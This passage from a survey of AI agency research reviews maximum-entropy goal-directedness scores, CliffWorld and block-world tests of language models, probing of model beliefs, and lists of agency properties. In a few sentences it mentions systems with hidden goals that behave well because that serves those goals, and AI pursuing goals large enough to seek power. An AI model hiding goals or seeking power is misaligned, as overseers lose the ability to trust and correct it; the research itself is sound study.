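The system's decisions must affect at least one target, but they need not affect the others. Suppose a robot fetches a red or a blue ball as instructed, and each instruction is equally likely. If the only target is the colour of the fetched ball, the robot scores 0, since it fetches each colour half the time. If the targets are the colour and the instruction, it scores 0.69, because a utility function can now reward a match between them. An observer who leaves the instruction out of the targets will therefore miss the goal-directedness of a system that follows instructions.

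### Distant goals and the steps towards them

Some systems may pursue outcomes too distant to test. According to the main theorem about target variables, if a system's decisions affect a distant variable *T* only through some nearer variables *S*, then its MEG towards *S* is at least as high as its MEG towards *T*.

The proof converts any utility function over *T* into one over *S*. It gives each value of *S* the average utility of the values of *T* that follow from it:

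*U*_S(*s*) = sum over *t* of P(*t* | *s*) × *U*_T(*t*)

Every policy then has the same expected utility on both scales, so both scales have the same maximum entropy policies. The observer who searches all utility functions over *S* will find these and perhaps some that do better.

Suppose the mouse has a 90% chance of being well fed tomorrow if it gets the cheese and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Any goal about tomorrow's hunger is then equivalent to a rescaled goal about cheese, so the mouse has the same score for both. If the cheese had no effect on tomorrow's hunger, a mouse that always went to it would score 0.69 towards the cheese and 0 towards tomorrow's hunger. So being directed at the nearer variable does not imply being directed at the more distant one.

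The whole effect must pass through the nearer variables. The mouse's position alone is not enough, because getting the cheese also depends on where the cheese is. A mouse that always reaches the cheese ends up on the left 50% of the time, and its score is 0 towards position but 0.69 towards cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that observers need not look arbitrarily far ahead, because a system directed at next week's outcomes must also be directed at tomorrow's. A low score for tomorrow would therefore limit the score for next week. This limit may be weak in practice, because to be sure of capturing the system's whole effect on next week, the observer would have to include nearly everything about tomorrow in the target. A target that detailed is likely to give a high score even to systems with no distant goal.

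### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind pushes the system one extra square up 30% of the time. The goal square gives a reward of 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. They scored each policy in two ways, against this reward and against any utility function over squares that a small neural network could learn.

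In one experiment they took a good policy and made it act at random a fraction ε of the time.

| ε | MEG, known reward | MEG, learned utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random. More surprisingly, at ε = 0.1 the learned utility predicts the policy far better than the reward the policy was built to earn. This is probably because a single careless move beside the cliff loses a lot of reward. The known-reward score depends only on the reward earned, so a few such moves lower it sharply, even though most of the policy's moves are as regular as before.

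The other experiment used optimal policies and enlarged the goal region from one square to four.

| Goal squares | MEG, known reward | MEG, learned utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

About 27 moves would score 37.8 if each were a choice among four options and the goal predicted all of them with certainty. An easier goal provides less evidence of purpose, because more policies do well at it by luck. The known-reward score falls by about half between one square and two but rises again at four, although MacDermott and colleagues describe it as decreasing as the task gets easier.

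The learned-utility score stays high throughout. Maps of where the policies spend their time show that with four goal squares, the optimal policy still heads for the nearest part of the region. A utility function that rewards only that part predicts the policy better than the real reward does. The best-fitting goal is therefore narrower than the one the policy was optimal for, so a high score is good evidence that a policy has some goal but poor evidence of what that goal is.

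With one goal square, the learned utility function scores lower than the known reward, although a search over all utility functions should do at least as well as any one of them. Network training can stop at a suboptimal solution, so MacDermott and colleagues treat the learned results as lower bounds.

### What the score depends on

If the targets include a system's observations and its actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does in each situation. MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring a language model against the text it writes would therefore not be very informative. They avoid the problem by letting the observer leave actions out of the targets. This does not help when another target variable records the action. For example, a mouse that always steps left scores 0.69 with respect to being in the left square.

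Leaving variables out can also hide a goal. A recommender that tries to keep people on a website may score near zero if the tester includes only users' political opinions as variables. MacDermott and colleagues criticise the causal definition for needing a variable for what the agent wants, but MEG needs one too. They accept that a low score may mean only that the chosen variables provide no evidence of a goal.

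The observer must also decide what the system can see. Suppose a mouse always follows a smell that correctly indicates where the cheese is four times in five. The mouse scores 0.69 if the model includes the smell, because it does the best it can, but 0.19 if the model treats it as seeing the cheese directly, because it then seems to err one time in five. Abel and colleagues would call this a choice of frame, and they count the maximum entropy principle itself among the extra commitments an observer brings.

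MEG also depends on which situations the system encounters. A mouse that always steps right scores 0.69 towards cheese if the cheese is always on the right, 0.37 if it is there nine times in ten, and 0 if it is there half the time, although its policy is the same in all three cases. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores even in the same environment, if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places. Unlike the causal definition, MEG does not require the observer to change the environment and watch for a response.

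A mouse that steps away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that steps towards it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. Anyone who disagrees can make the score negative when a policy does worse than chance. The unsigned score is useful for testing whether a system is pursuing anything, and the signed score for testing whether it is pursuing a particular goal.

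### Stones, thermostats and Go

A stone with only one possible behaviour scores 0, because the maximum score for one option is ln 1. But if the observer again treats the stone's size as a choice among a thousand values, the stone scores ln 1,000, or 6.9, for the goal of blocking the pipe. This problem affects MEG as much as it affects Orseau and colleagues' calculation.

The thermostat's score depends on the target. In the earlier decision problem, heating raises the chance of warmth by 0.8 when the room is cold and by 0.1 when it is warm. Suppose the room is cold half the time. If the goal is warmth alone, the best rule is to keep the heating on always, so a thermostat that switches it off when the room is warm scores only 0.22 per decision. If the goal also includes saving fuel, the thermostat's rule is the only optimal one, and it scores 0.69.

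These scores add up over time. A thermostat that decides once a minute can score about 1,000 in a day. AlphaGo's policy network chooses among at most 361 points, so it can score at most 5.9 per move, or 590 in a game of 100 moves. MEG therefore measures the amount of evidence for a goal, not how sophisticated its pursuit is, since the thermostat is hardly more of an agent than AlphaGo's network. Dividing each score by its upper limit would remove the effect of length, but the thermostat would then get the highest possible score.

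As with Orseau and colleagues' likelihoods, nobody can calculate the network's real score. MacDermott and colleagues expect the computation to be intractable in many large problems, and they ran their own experiments on a laptop. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the system's environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough. Freezing a policy does not change its score, since MEG depends only on the policy and not on how it came about.

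A system can get a low score because it is unable to achieve a goal or because it is indifferent to it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for behavioural measures in general in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, and add that a system with hidden goals may behave well because that serves those goals. They also cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that any gap between a system's model of the world and the world itself limits what an observer can infer about the system's goals from its behaviour.

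### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises several objections to MEG specifically. In the simplest, the mouse is in a grid without cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that every strategy is then equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese, and the definition counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

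The proposition about influence gives the opposite result. Without cheese, every policy has the same expected utility, so the random policy is the only candidate and all mice score 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. But a score of 0 means that the goal predicts behaviour no better than chance, so the behaviours are equal only in that none is directed at the cheese.

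A narrower version of the objection still holds. A mouse that wrongly believes there is cheese, and searches every likely corner for it, also scores 0 towards cheese, because MEG works out the candidates from the real environment. Biehl and Virgo's approach allows for false beliefs, so it can describe this mouse as wanting cheese. Arghal and colleagues try to address this by also judging an agent's actions against the beliefs they decode from inside it.

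In another variant, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it steps. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the proposition covers this case, because a modeller could draw the mouse's steps as leading to different states with the same utility. The proposition assumes that no causal path runs from the decision to the goal, and here a path might run through the mouse's position. But the mouse still scores 0, because it ends up in the hole equally often under every policy. It could score above 0 for a different target, such as the side from which it falls in, because the score depends on which variables are chosen, as MacDermott and colleagues concede.

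The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse may want one piece of cheese or any cheese, and MEG gives both goals the same score where they call for the same behaviour. Orseau and colleagues' list of goals has the same problem. A better experiment can separate some such goals. If a mouse between cheddar and brie always goes to the cheddar, it scores 0.69 towards cheddar and 0 towards cheese in general. But no experiment rules out every more detailed goal, such as cheddar on weekdays, and in CliffWorld the search settled on a goal that was too narrow. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that MEG cannot identify a system's goal. It can still compare how well particular goals predict the system's behaviour in a particular setting, which is all it is defined to do.

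The last example puts two mice in one grid. Each can smell the cheese and respond to the other's move, and they move at the same time. Each decision then influences the other, so the causal graph contains a loop, and MEG is defined only for graphs without loops. Letting the mice take turns removes the loop, but the problem is still hard. If the first mouse steps away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first expects the second to do. Game theory has methods for such problems, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

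An observer could treat the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the environment and calculate the first mouse's score as usual. This score would describe how well the first mouse does against the second mouse's current policy, but it would poorly predict what either mouse does once the other adapts. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that real AI systems act among people and other AI systems that adapt.

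MacDermott and colleagues think that looking inside a system might eventually reveal which variables its goals concern, and they hope to apply MEG to a network's internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this as well. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. They concede that the choice of classifier may be to blame, though linear and non-linear ones both failed. The experiment also provides little evidence about activations, the values a network computes while handling a particular input, which Arghal and colleagues examine.

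## Testing language models for goal-directedness

The criteria described so far are impractical to compute for a large language model, and a maximum entropy score is not very informative when the target variable is the model's own text. A simpler test is to put a goal in the model's instructions, let the model act, and measure how well it achieves the goal. But, as with a maximum entropy score, a bad result may mean either that the model isn't pursuing the goal or that it lacks the skill to achieve it.

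*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. It measures this by comparing what the model achieves with what it could have achieved.

### Adjusting for capability

Their measure is a ratio:

GD = (*A* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)

*A* is the model's average score on a task, *R* is the average score of a policy that acts at random, and *C* is the score the model would get by using its capabilities fully. A model that uses its capabilities fully has a value of 1, and one that performs at chance has a value of 0. A negative value means the model does worse than chance, and a value above 1 means the testers underestimated its capabilities.

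Suppose two mice each get the cheese four times in five. Getting it is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, so each mouse has an expected utility of 0.6. A mouse's score is its expected utility divided by the highest it could achieve. The first mouse can see the cheese and could get it every time, so its score is 0.6 / 1 = 0.6. The second can only follow a smell that is right four times in five, so it cannot do better than 0.6 and its score is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. A maximum entropy score depends on what the observer assumes each mouse can sense, whereas Everitt and colleagues measure capability.

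One test of goal-directedness uses tasks that divide into parts. In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, using an instrument that gives noisy readings of each block's height. The model first does only the part of estimating a single block's height, and its errors are recorded. A simulated builder then makes errors of the same size but always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The average height of the simulated towers is *C*. If the blocks measure 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm, a random pair averages 15 cm. If *C* is 16.8 cm and the model's own towers average 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

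This measure does not separate agents from tools. A pocket calculator that multiplies as accurately within a long sum as in a standalone multiplication would score 1, because it always uses its full capability. Applying the measure requires assuming that the system has a goal, and the score estimates how fully the system uses its capability to pursue that goal. The formula gives no score for a stone that cannot move towards cheese, because *A*, *R* and *C* are all equal and the calculation divides zero by zero. Rajcic and Søgaard nevertheless suggest that adjusting for capability could in theory deal with such odd cases.

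### Results from the block world

Everitt and colleagues used four main tasks, each with three, four or five blocks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, name the division into two towers that makes the lower one as tall as possible | Thinking of divisions, evaluating them, choosing the best |
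| Plan and execute | Build those two towers | The same skills, plus building a requested arrangement |
| Combined | Build the two towers without being told the heights | All of the above |

Resisting disruption and distraction is a mark of goal-directedness in people, so the plan-and-execute task made one action in five go wrong at random and added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to one status update in five.

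Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, each 30 times for every combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but the gap was too small to be certain.

The clearest sign of slack was that every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Fewer readings make mistakes more likely because each reading has a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. With one reading per block, a 9 cm block looks shorter than an 8 cm block about one time in five, compared with less than one time in a hundred with nine readings per block. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that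 it should probably take more readings, took none and built a poor tower.

A model's goal-directedness could be higher or lower than its performance alone would suggest. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness in that task because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a requested arrangement as a separate task, but did no better than the other models on the full task, which lowered their goal-directedness scores.

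The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues compared this order with two tests of persistence similar to those psychologists use. In one, a tower of 15 blocks collapses partway through and the model can rebuild it or give up. In the other, they counted how many readings a model takes of a single block when each additional reading is worth less than the last. Both gave a similar ranking, except for the Gemini models in the tower test and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the measuring test. The number of readings is an imperfect sign of persistence because weaker models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output.

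Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on the information-gathering task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter worsened it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below the level its measuring skill made possible.

### Unwilling or unable

The measure counts the gap between a model's separate skills and its overall result as a lack of goal-directedness, but the gap could have other causes. Long conversations can degrade a model's performance, so Everitt and colleagues also led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation. The measure also assumes that a model understands how the parts fit together. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always did, although on three of the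 tasks they needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

More recently, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found a similar gap but explained it differently in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. They tested 17 fast systems that choose from a list of actions without writing out reasoning, along with GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model. They took 19,663 frozen moments from tasks such as household simulations, customer service and web browsing. For each moment, they asked what the agent should do next and separately asked factual questions, such as whether its last action had succeeded and what it was carrying.

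GPT-6.1 Sol chose a correct action 88 per cent of the time and answered every factual question correctly 94 per cent of the time. It had all the facts right in 85 per cent of the cases where it chose a wrong action. Li and colleagues also generated situations in which the facts they asked about were enough to determine the correct action. Some systems read every fact correctly and chose perfectly when given the facts, but were 20 to 45 percentage points less accurate when they had to do both at once. A short program that combined the systems' own factual answers chose correctly at least 96 per cent of the time.

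These systems can do each part of the task but not the whole, so they score low on Everitt and colleagues' measure. Li and colleagues call this a failure to combine facts into a decision, which is the more natural description here because a system that chooses in a single pass has little opportunity to try harder. Such a gap is therefore not enough to show unwillingness. In the block world, there is more evidence of unwillingness, because the models took few readings although they could take any number, and because encouragement helped. But encouragement closed only part of the gap, so some of the rest may be due to a lack of skill.

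Even a real lack of effort may reflect another goal. Developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A lazy model, one trained to be brief, and one with a hidden goal could all get the same low score.

### Comparing actions with decoded beliefs

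Arghal and colleagues looked inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to see whether its mistakes made sense given what it seemed to believe. The model had to find its way to a goal in 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. It attempted each grid ten times. At every step it received the whole grid as text, including the walls, its own position and the goal, and chose one move.

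A move counted as correct if it was on a shortest route to the goal. The model's moves were correct 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a particular layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

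Yet when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, which now had no use, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not fully override that association.

To read the model's beliefs, the researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but often missed walls. The researchers then compared the model's actual moves with the best moves for the map decoded by the probe.

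| Density of walls | Moves correct on the real grid | Moves correct on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were correct on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open floor) | 100% | 94.6% | no wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues report that on average 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been correct on the map decoded from the model. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This kind of evidence is needed to recognise a system that pursues a goal on mistaken beliefs. But the explanation works least well in mazes, where the model makes most of its mistakes. A third of its moves there are wrong, and the decoded map accounts for little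 more than a third of those. Some matches on the more open grids could also be luck, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good there and a slightly wrong map can easily make a different pair look best.

The model's actions generally fit the real grid better than they fit the map decoded by the probe. The reverse should be true if the map were exactly what the model believed and the model acted on its beliefs, so the probe probably captures only part of what the model knows. When several candidate positions are allowed for the model and the goal, the actions fit the decoded map better than the real grid. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty, but part of the improvement is automatic, because more moves count as correct when there are more candidate positions.

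After the model reasoned, the probe's accuracy at reading the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42 to 66 per cent. Plans of five or more moves were easier to decode before reasoning, but even then the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. Reasoning seems to make the model focus on its next step and lose information about the rest of the route.

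These results don't establish that the decoded beliefs cause the moves. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the model or goal was elsewhere. This changed the moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing them in a single layer at the positions used for decoding had no effect.

The result also seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that most wrong actions come after the model has read its situation correctly. The two studies tested different models on different tasks, and they measured beliefs differently. A model can answer direct questions about its situation correctly and still use a less precise version of it when choosing what to do. Neither study used both ways of measuring beliefs on the same mistakes.

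### Classifiers that look for goal-directedness itself

Arghal and colleagues decode facts that they can check against the grid. In an earlier experiment, Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness directly. Their 2024 work on small decision problems compared policies made for random reward functions with policies drawn at random, and they extended the idea to Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B.

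They reasoned that if only a few states in an environment carry a reward, a good policy has to look far ahead to reach them, so they took success in such environments as a sign of goal-directedness. For what they considered an equivalent in the language model, they trained copies of it further on school mathematics problems, correcting some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) of each solution and others on only one or ten random tokens. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their activations.

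Xu and Rivera tested the classifier on copies trained with a different set of mathematics problems. It rated the copies corrected on one token as the most sparsely trained, followed by those corrected on ten and then those corrected on every token. They report accuracy above 70 per cent for the fully corrected copies. The experiment shows that the density of training leaves a trace that carries over to new data. This is only weakly linked to goal-directedness, because a copy corrected on one token per solution still learns to imitate the same solutions with less feedback, and its training does not reward looking further ahead.

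Xu and Rivera had already found a similar problem in a simple taxi game. They trained classifiers to recognise policies made for reward functions. When they changed 70 to 80 actions in some policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers' ratings barely changed. The ratings also did not change when they swapped every action in a way that kept a stationary taxi stationary. They concluded that the classifiers were mainly detecting how often a policy leaves the taxi where it is. They also acknowledged that the language-model classifier might be detecting quirks of the training method.

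Rajcic and Søgaard object to this kind of method in general. Such a classifier learns from examples that its makers have labelled as goal-directed, so it inherits the notion of a goal in those examples. Without an independent criterion, nobody can check whether it generalises correctly to other cases. Rajcic and Søgaard add that different systems may pursue the same goal through quite different internal processes, and that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse could learn to find cheese while representing only "something yellow". Whether it is looking for cheese then depends on what else in its world is yellow.

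The objection applies strongly to Xu and Rivera's classifier, whose labels came from a training recipe. It applies less to Arghal and colleagues' probes, because a goal square has a definite position. But finding that position represented inside a model does not show that the model is trying to get there, since a model that only had to describe the grid would presumably represent the position too.

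### One answer and a running loop

The block world offers some evidence about whether a model that answers one question differs from the same model running in a loop. In the cognitive-effort task, the model can answer in one reply, while in the plan-and-execute task it has to solve the same puzzle and then build the towers step by step. Several models reached full goal-directedness on the cognitive-effort task but not on others. The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across tasks, so Everitt and colleagues think goal-directedness is partly a property of the model rather than the task.

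A full score on a single reply shows only that the model used the skills the testers had measured. It doesn't show whether the model would have answered differently if its answer had different effects, which Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent requires.

A loop lets a model learn from earlier steps, and the tests provide the least evidence about this. In Arghal and colleagues' main experiment, the model can see the whole grid at every step, so it doesn't need to remember anything. They also hid the parts of the grid that the model had not yet come near. GPT-OSS-20B then retraced its steps needlessly and headed for known dead ends, although it had a full record of its earlier moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same. Both reasoned almost entirely about their current position. Arghal and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected a lack of skill or a lack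 of goal-directedness, and left the problem for later work.

Li and colleagues found that removing the history of earlier steps sharply reduces accuracy wherever those steps matter, so the systems they tested do use a record. But each question concerns a single moment, and most of these moments come from simulated environments where scripted players produced the history. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model keeps to a goal through a long series of its own actions and mistakes. The collapsing tower test comes closer, because the model has to decide whether to resume after losing its work. Even there, the instructions supply the goal, and the whole test takes place within one conversation.

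## Definitions that list several properties

Dennett, Orseau and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and MacDermott and colleagues each reduce agency to a single test or score. Many other researchers describe it as a list of properties that a system can have to different extents. Bengio and colleagues' three pillars are a short example. The longer lists cover matters that the formal criteria leave out, such as how much a system does without asking anyone, but unlike the formal criteria, most of them rely on judgement rather than calculation.

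### The early lists

In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed a weak and a strong notion of agency. Wilson and colleagues summarise the weak notion as four properties: the system runs independently (autonomy), communicates with others (social ability), perceives its surroundings and responds (reactivity), and takes the initiative towards goals (pro-activeness). The strong notion adds capacities usually associated with people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings did not think that the field agreed on this. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes their remark that the question of what an agent is was "embarrassing for the agent-based computing community".

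Richard Ngo's 2020 essay series *AGI Safety from First Principles* lists six traits of a highly agentic AI:

- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take distant and long-term effects into account.
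- Coherence: all of it works towards the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

Ngo treated each trait as a spectrum and did not claim that the list was complete. He included scale because he was asking whether advanced AI might pursue goals large enough to make it seek power.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) lists four characteristics of agentic systems. Underspecification is how far a system can achieve a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on one another over time or on predictions about the distant future.

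Chan and colleagues say that these characteristics indicate agency especially in combination. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed systems, adopts the same four and looks for a combination of them "to some significant degree". Neither work sets a minimum. A thermostat turns on the heating with no human in between but follows an exact rule, while a chatbot works out how to answer but usually needs a person to act on the answer. Each scores higher than the other on one characteristic, so ranking them requires deciding how much each characteristic counts.

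### Profiles with levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions and explain what each is for. Autonomy, which they adapt from the levels used for self-driving cars, shows how much oversight a system needs. Efficacy, the ability to perceive and affect an environment, shows how much harm it could do. Goal complexity shows how hard it is to check that the system does what people want. Generality shows whether rules for one sector are enough. Efficacy and goal complexity also work as minimum requirements, because a system that cannot affect its environment or pursues no goal is not an agent.

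| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The levels leave room for disagreement. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters, and comprehensive control of a simulated environment counts as level 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say AlphaGo has completely mastered its domain, yet they rate its efficacy at level 1 because the rules of Go limit what it can affect. They rate ChatGPT-3.5 at level 3 for goal complexity, which requires breaking a complex goal into subgoals. But they also observe that it lacks the reasoning to do this when goals are complex enough.

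They suggest that empowerment could make efficacy more exact, and Wilson and colleagues use it as a measure of agency itself. Empowerment is the most information that a system's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next. A mouse that always ends up on the side it chose has an empowerment of 1 bit. If ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time, its empowerment falls to 0.19 bits, and if ice sends it the wrong way half the time, it falls to 0. These figures are the same whether the mouse is after cheese or wandering at random, so empowerment measures what a system could bring about, regardless of what it is trying to do.

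### Lists with entry requirements

Some definitions set minimum requirements for agents and then grade the systems that meet them. Bent's *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* sets three. The system must change its environment in a lasting and observable way, pursue goals through plans of several steps, and keep a record of the state of its environment between interactions. A basic chatbot fails the first requirement and a system without memory fails the last. AlphaGo's policy network also fails, because it treats each position separately. Systems that pass are rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity and temporal coherence.

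Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues. A system has what they call functional agency if it meets three conditions:

1. It generates actions towards an objective, using information from its environment.
2. It can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
3. When that relationship changes, it adapts its behaviour so as to keep up or improve its performance.

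Each condition can be met to different degrees. For example, a system may adapt by using context, by updating its parameters, or by reflecting on how it learns, as people can. A thermostat is not an agent under this definition because it has no model of outcomes and never adapts, and its designers' role in creating it does not change that.

The condition about representing outcomes excludes some systems that the causal definition could admit. Suppose a mouse can't see the cheese, so it repeats its last step if that step succeeded and otherwise goes the other way. If the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, the mouse goes right nine times in ten, and if the odds reverse, so does its behaviour. The mouse adapts, but it remembers only its last step and whether that step worked, which is hardly a model of how actions lead to outcomes. Language models are harder to classify. Miehling and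 colleagues credit them with correlations between prompts and responses, but it is unclear how those correlations represent the effects of actions.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, names four properties: persistence, autonomy, goal-directedness and operation in an open environment, meaning one that cannot be fully modeled in advance. He points out that older software has each of these properties separately. His working definition has four parts: a goal, a memory, an interface to an environment, and a policy generator, which works out courses of action while the system runs. Under this definition, a program that restores a computer cluster to a set state by applying fixed corrections is not an agent, and by the same reasoning neither is a thermostat. A language model without memory is not an agent either.

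This definition depends mainly on the difference between generating a policy and executing one. Foster admits that a trained model is a fixed function while it runs, so a critic could say that it only executes a very complicated policy. He answers that nobody listed the model's behaviours in advance or gave it a model of the particular task. This distinguishes systems by what their designers specified, which an observer of the finished system may not be able to see.

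Wilson and colleagues think that autonomy and goal-directedness miss much of what people mean by agency, so they draw three criteria from philosophy. Intentionality means that a system's actions come from its own beliefs and desires. Rationality means that its decisions follow from its understanding of the world. Explainability means that an observer can trace its actions to those internal states. Oddly, the explainability criterion implies that an uninterpretable neural network would become more of an agent as researchers got better at interpreting it, even if the network itself stayed the same.

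### How far the lists agree

Lassiter and Bent use Bent's five dimensions to organise their compendium of methods for evaluating agents. The lists can be compared on the same dimensions. Some of the placements below are debatable, and social ability and explainability do not fit any of the dimensions.

| List | Environmental interaction | Learning and adaptation | Autonomy | Goal-directed behaviour | Temporal coherence |
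|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings (weak) | reactivity | – | autonomy | pro-activeness | – |
| Ngo | self-awareness | flexibility | – | planning, consequentialism, scale | coherence |
| Chan and colleagues | directness of impact | – | underspecification | goal-directedness, long-term planning | – |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | efficacy | generality | autonomy | goal complexity | – |
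| Miehling and colleagues | outcome model | adaptation | – | action generation | – |
| Foster | open environment | – | autonomy | goal-directedness | persistence |
| Wilson and colleagues | – | rationality | intentionality | intentionality | – |

Goal-directed behaviour is the only property in all seven lists. Six include some form of interaction with an environment, five include autonomy, four include adaptation and two include persistence or coherence over time. The agreement on goals is of limited help because most of the lists give no way to tell whether a system has a goal. Chan and colleagues' phrase "acts as if" does not solve this, since any system with outputs acts as if it had some goal. An evaluator would also need one of the formal criteria to apply such a list strictly.

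Autonomy is less settled than its five entries suggest. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find it in all seven definitions they collect, but one of those definitions, from a 1995 textbook, includes only sensing and acting. The word also has several meanings. Miehling and colleagues distinguish choosing the means to a given goal from choosing the goal, and their definition requires only choosing the means. Wilson and colleagues do not consider an action on someone else's behalf fully autonomous, so by their standard an assistant that does as its user asks would not be fully autonomous.

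Lassiter and Bent collect four scales of autonomy. The first grades systems by the tasks they can do alone, the second by the role they play for the user, and the third by the role left to the user, from operator to observer. The fourth grades them by whether a human must approve an action or can only stop it. The second scale, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, runs from tool at the lowest level to agent at the highest, where an agent is a fully autonomous system. Lassiter and Bent note that most systems people now call agents would not qualify as agents on this scale.

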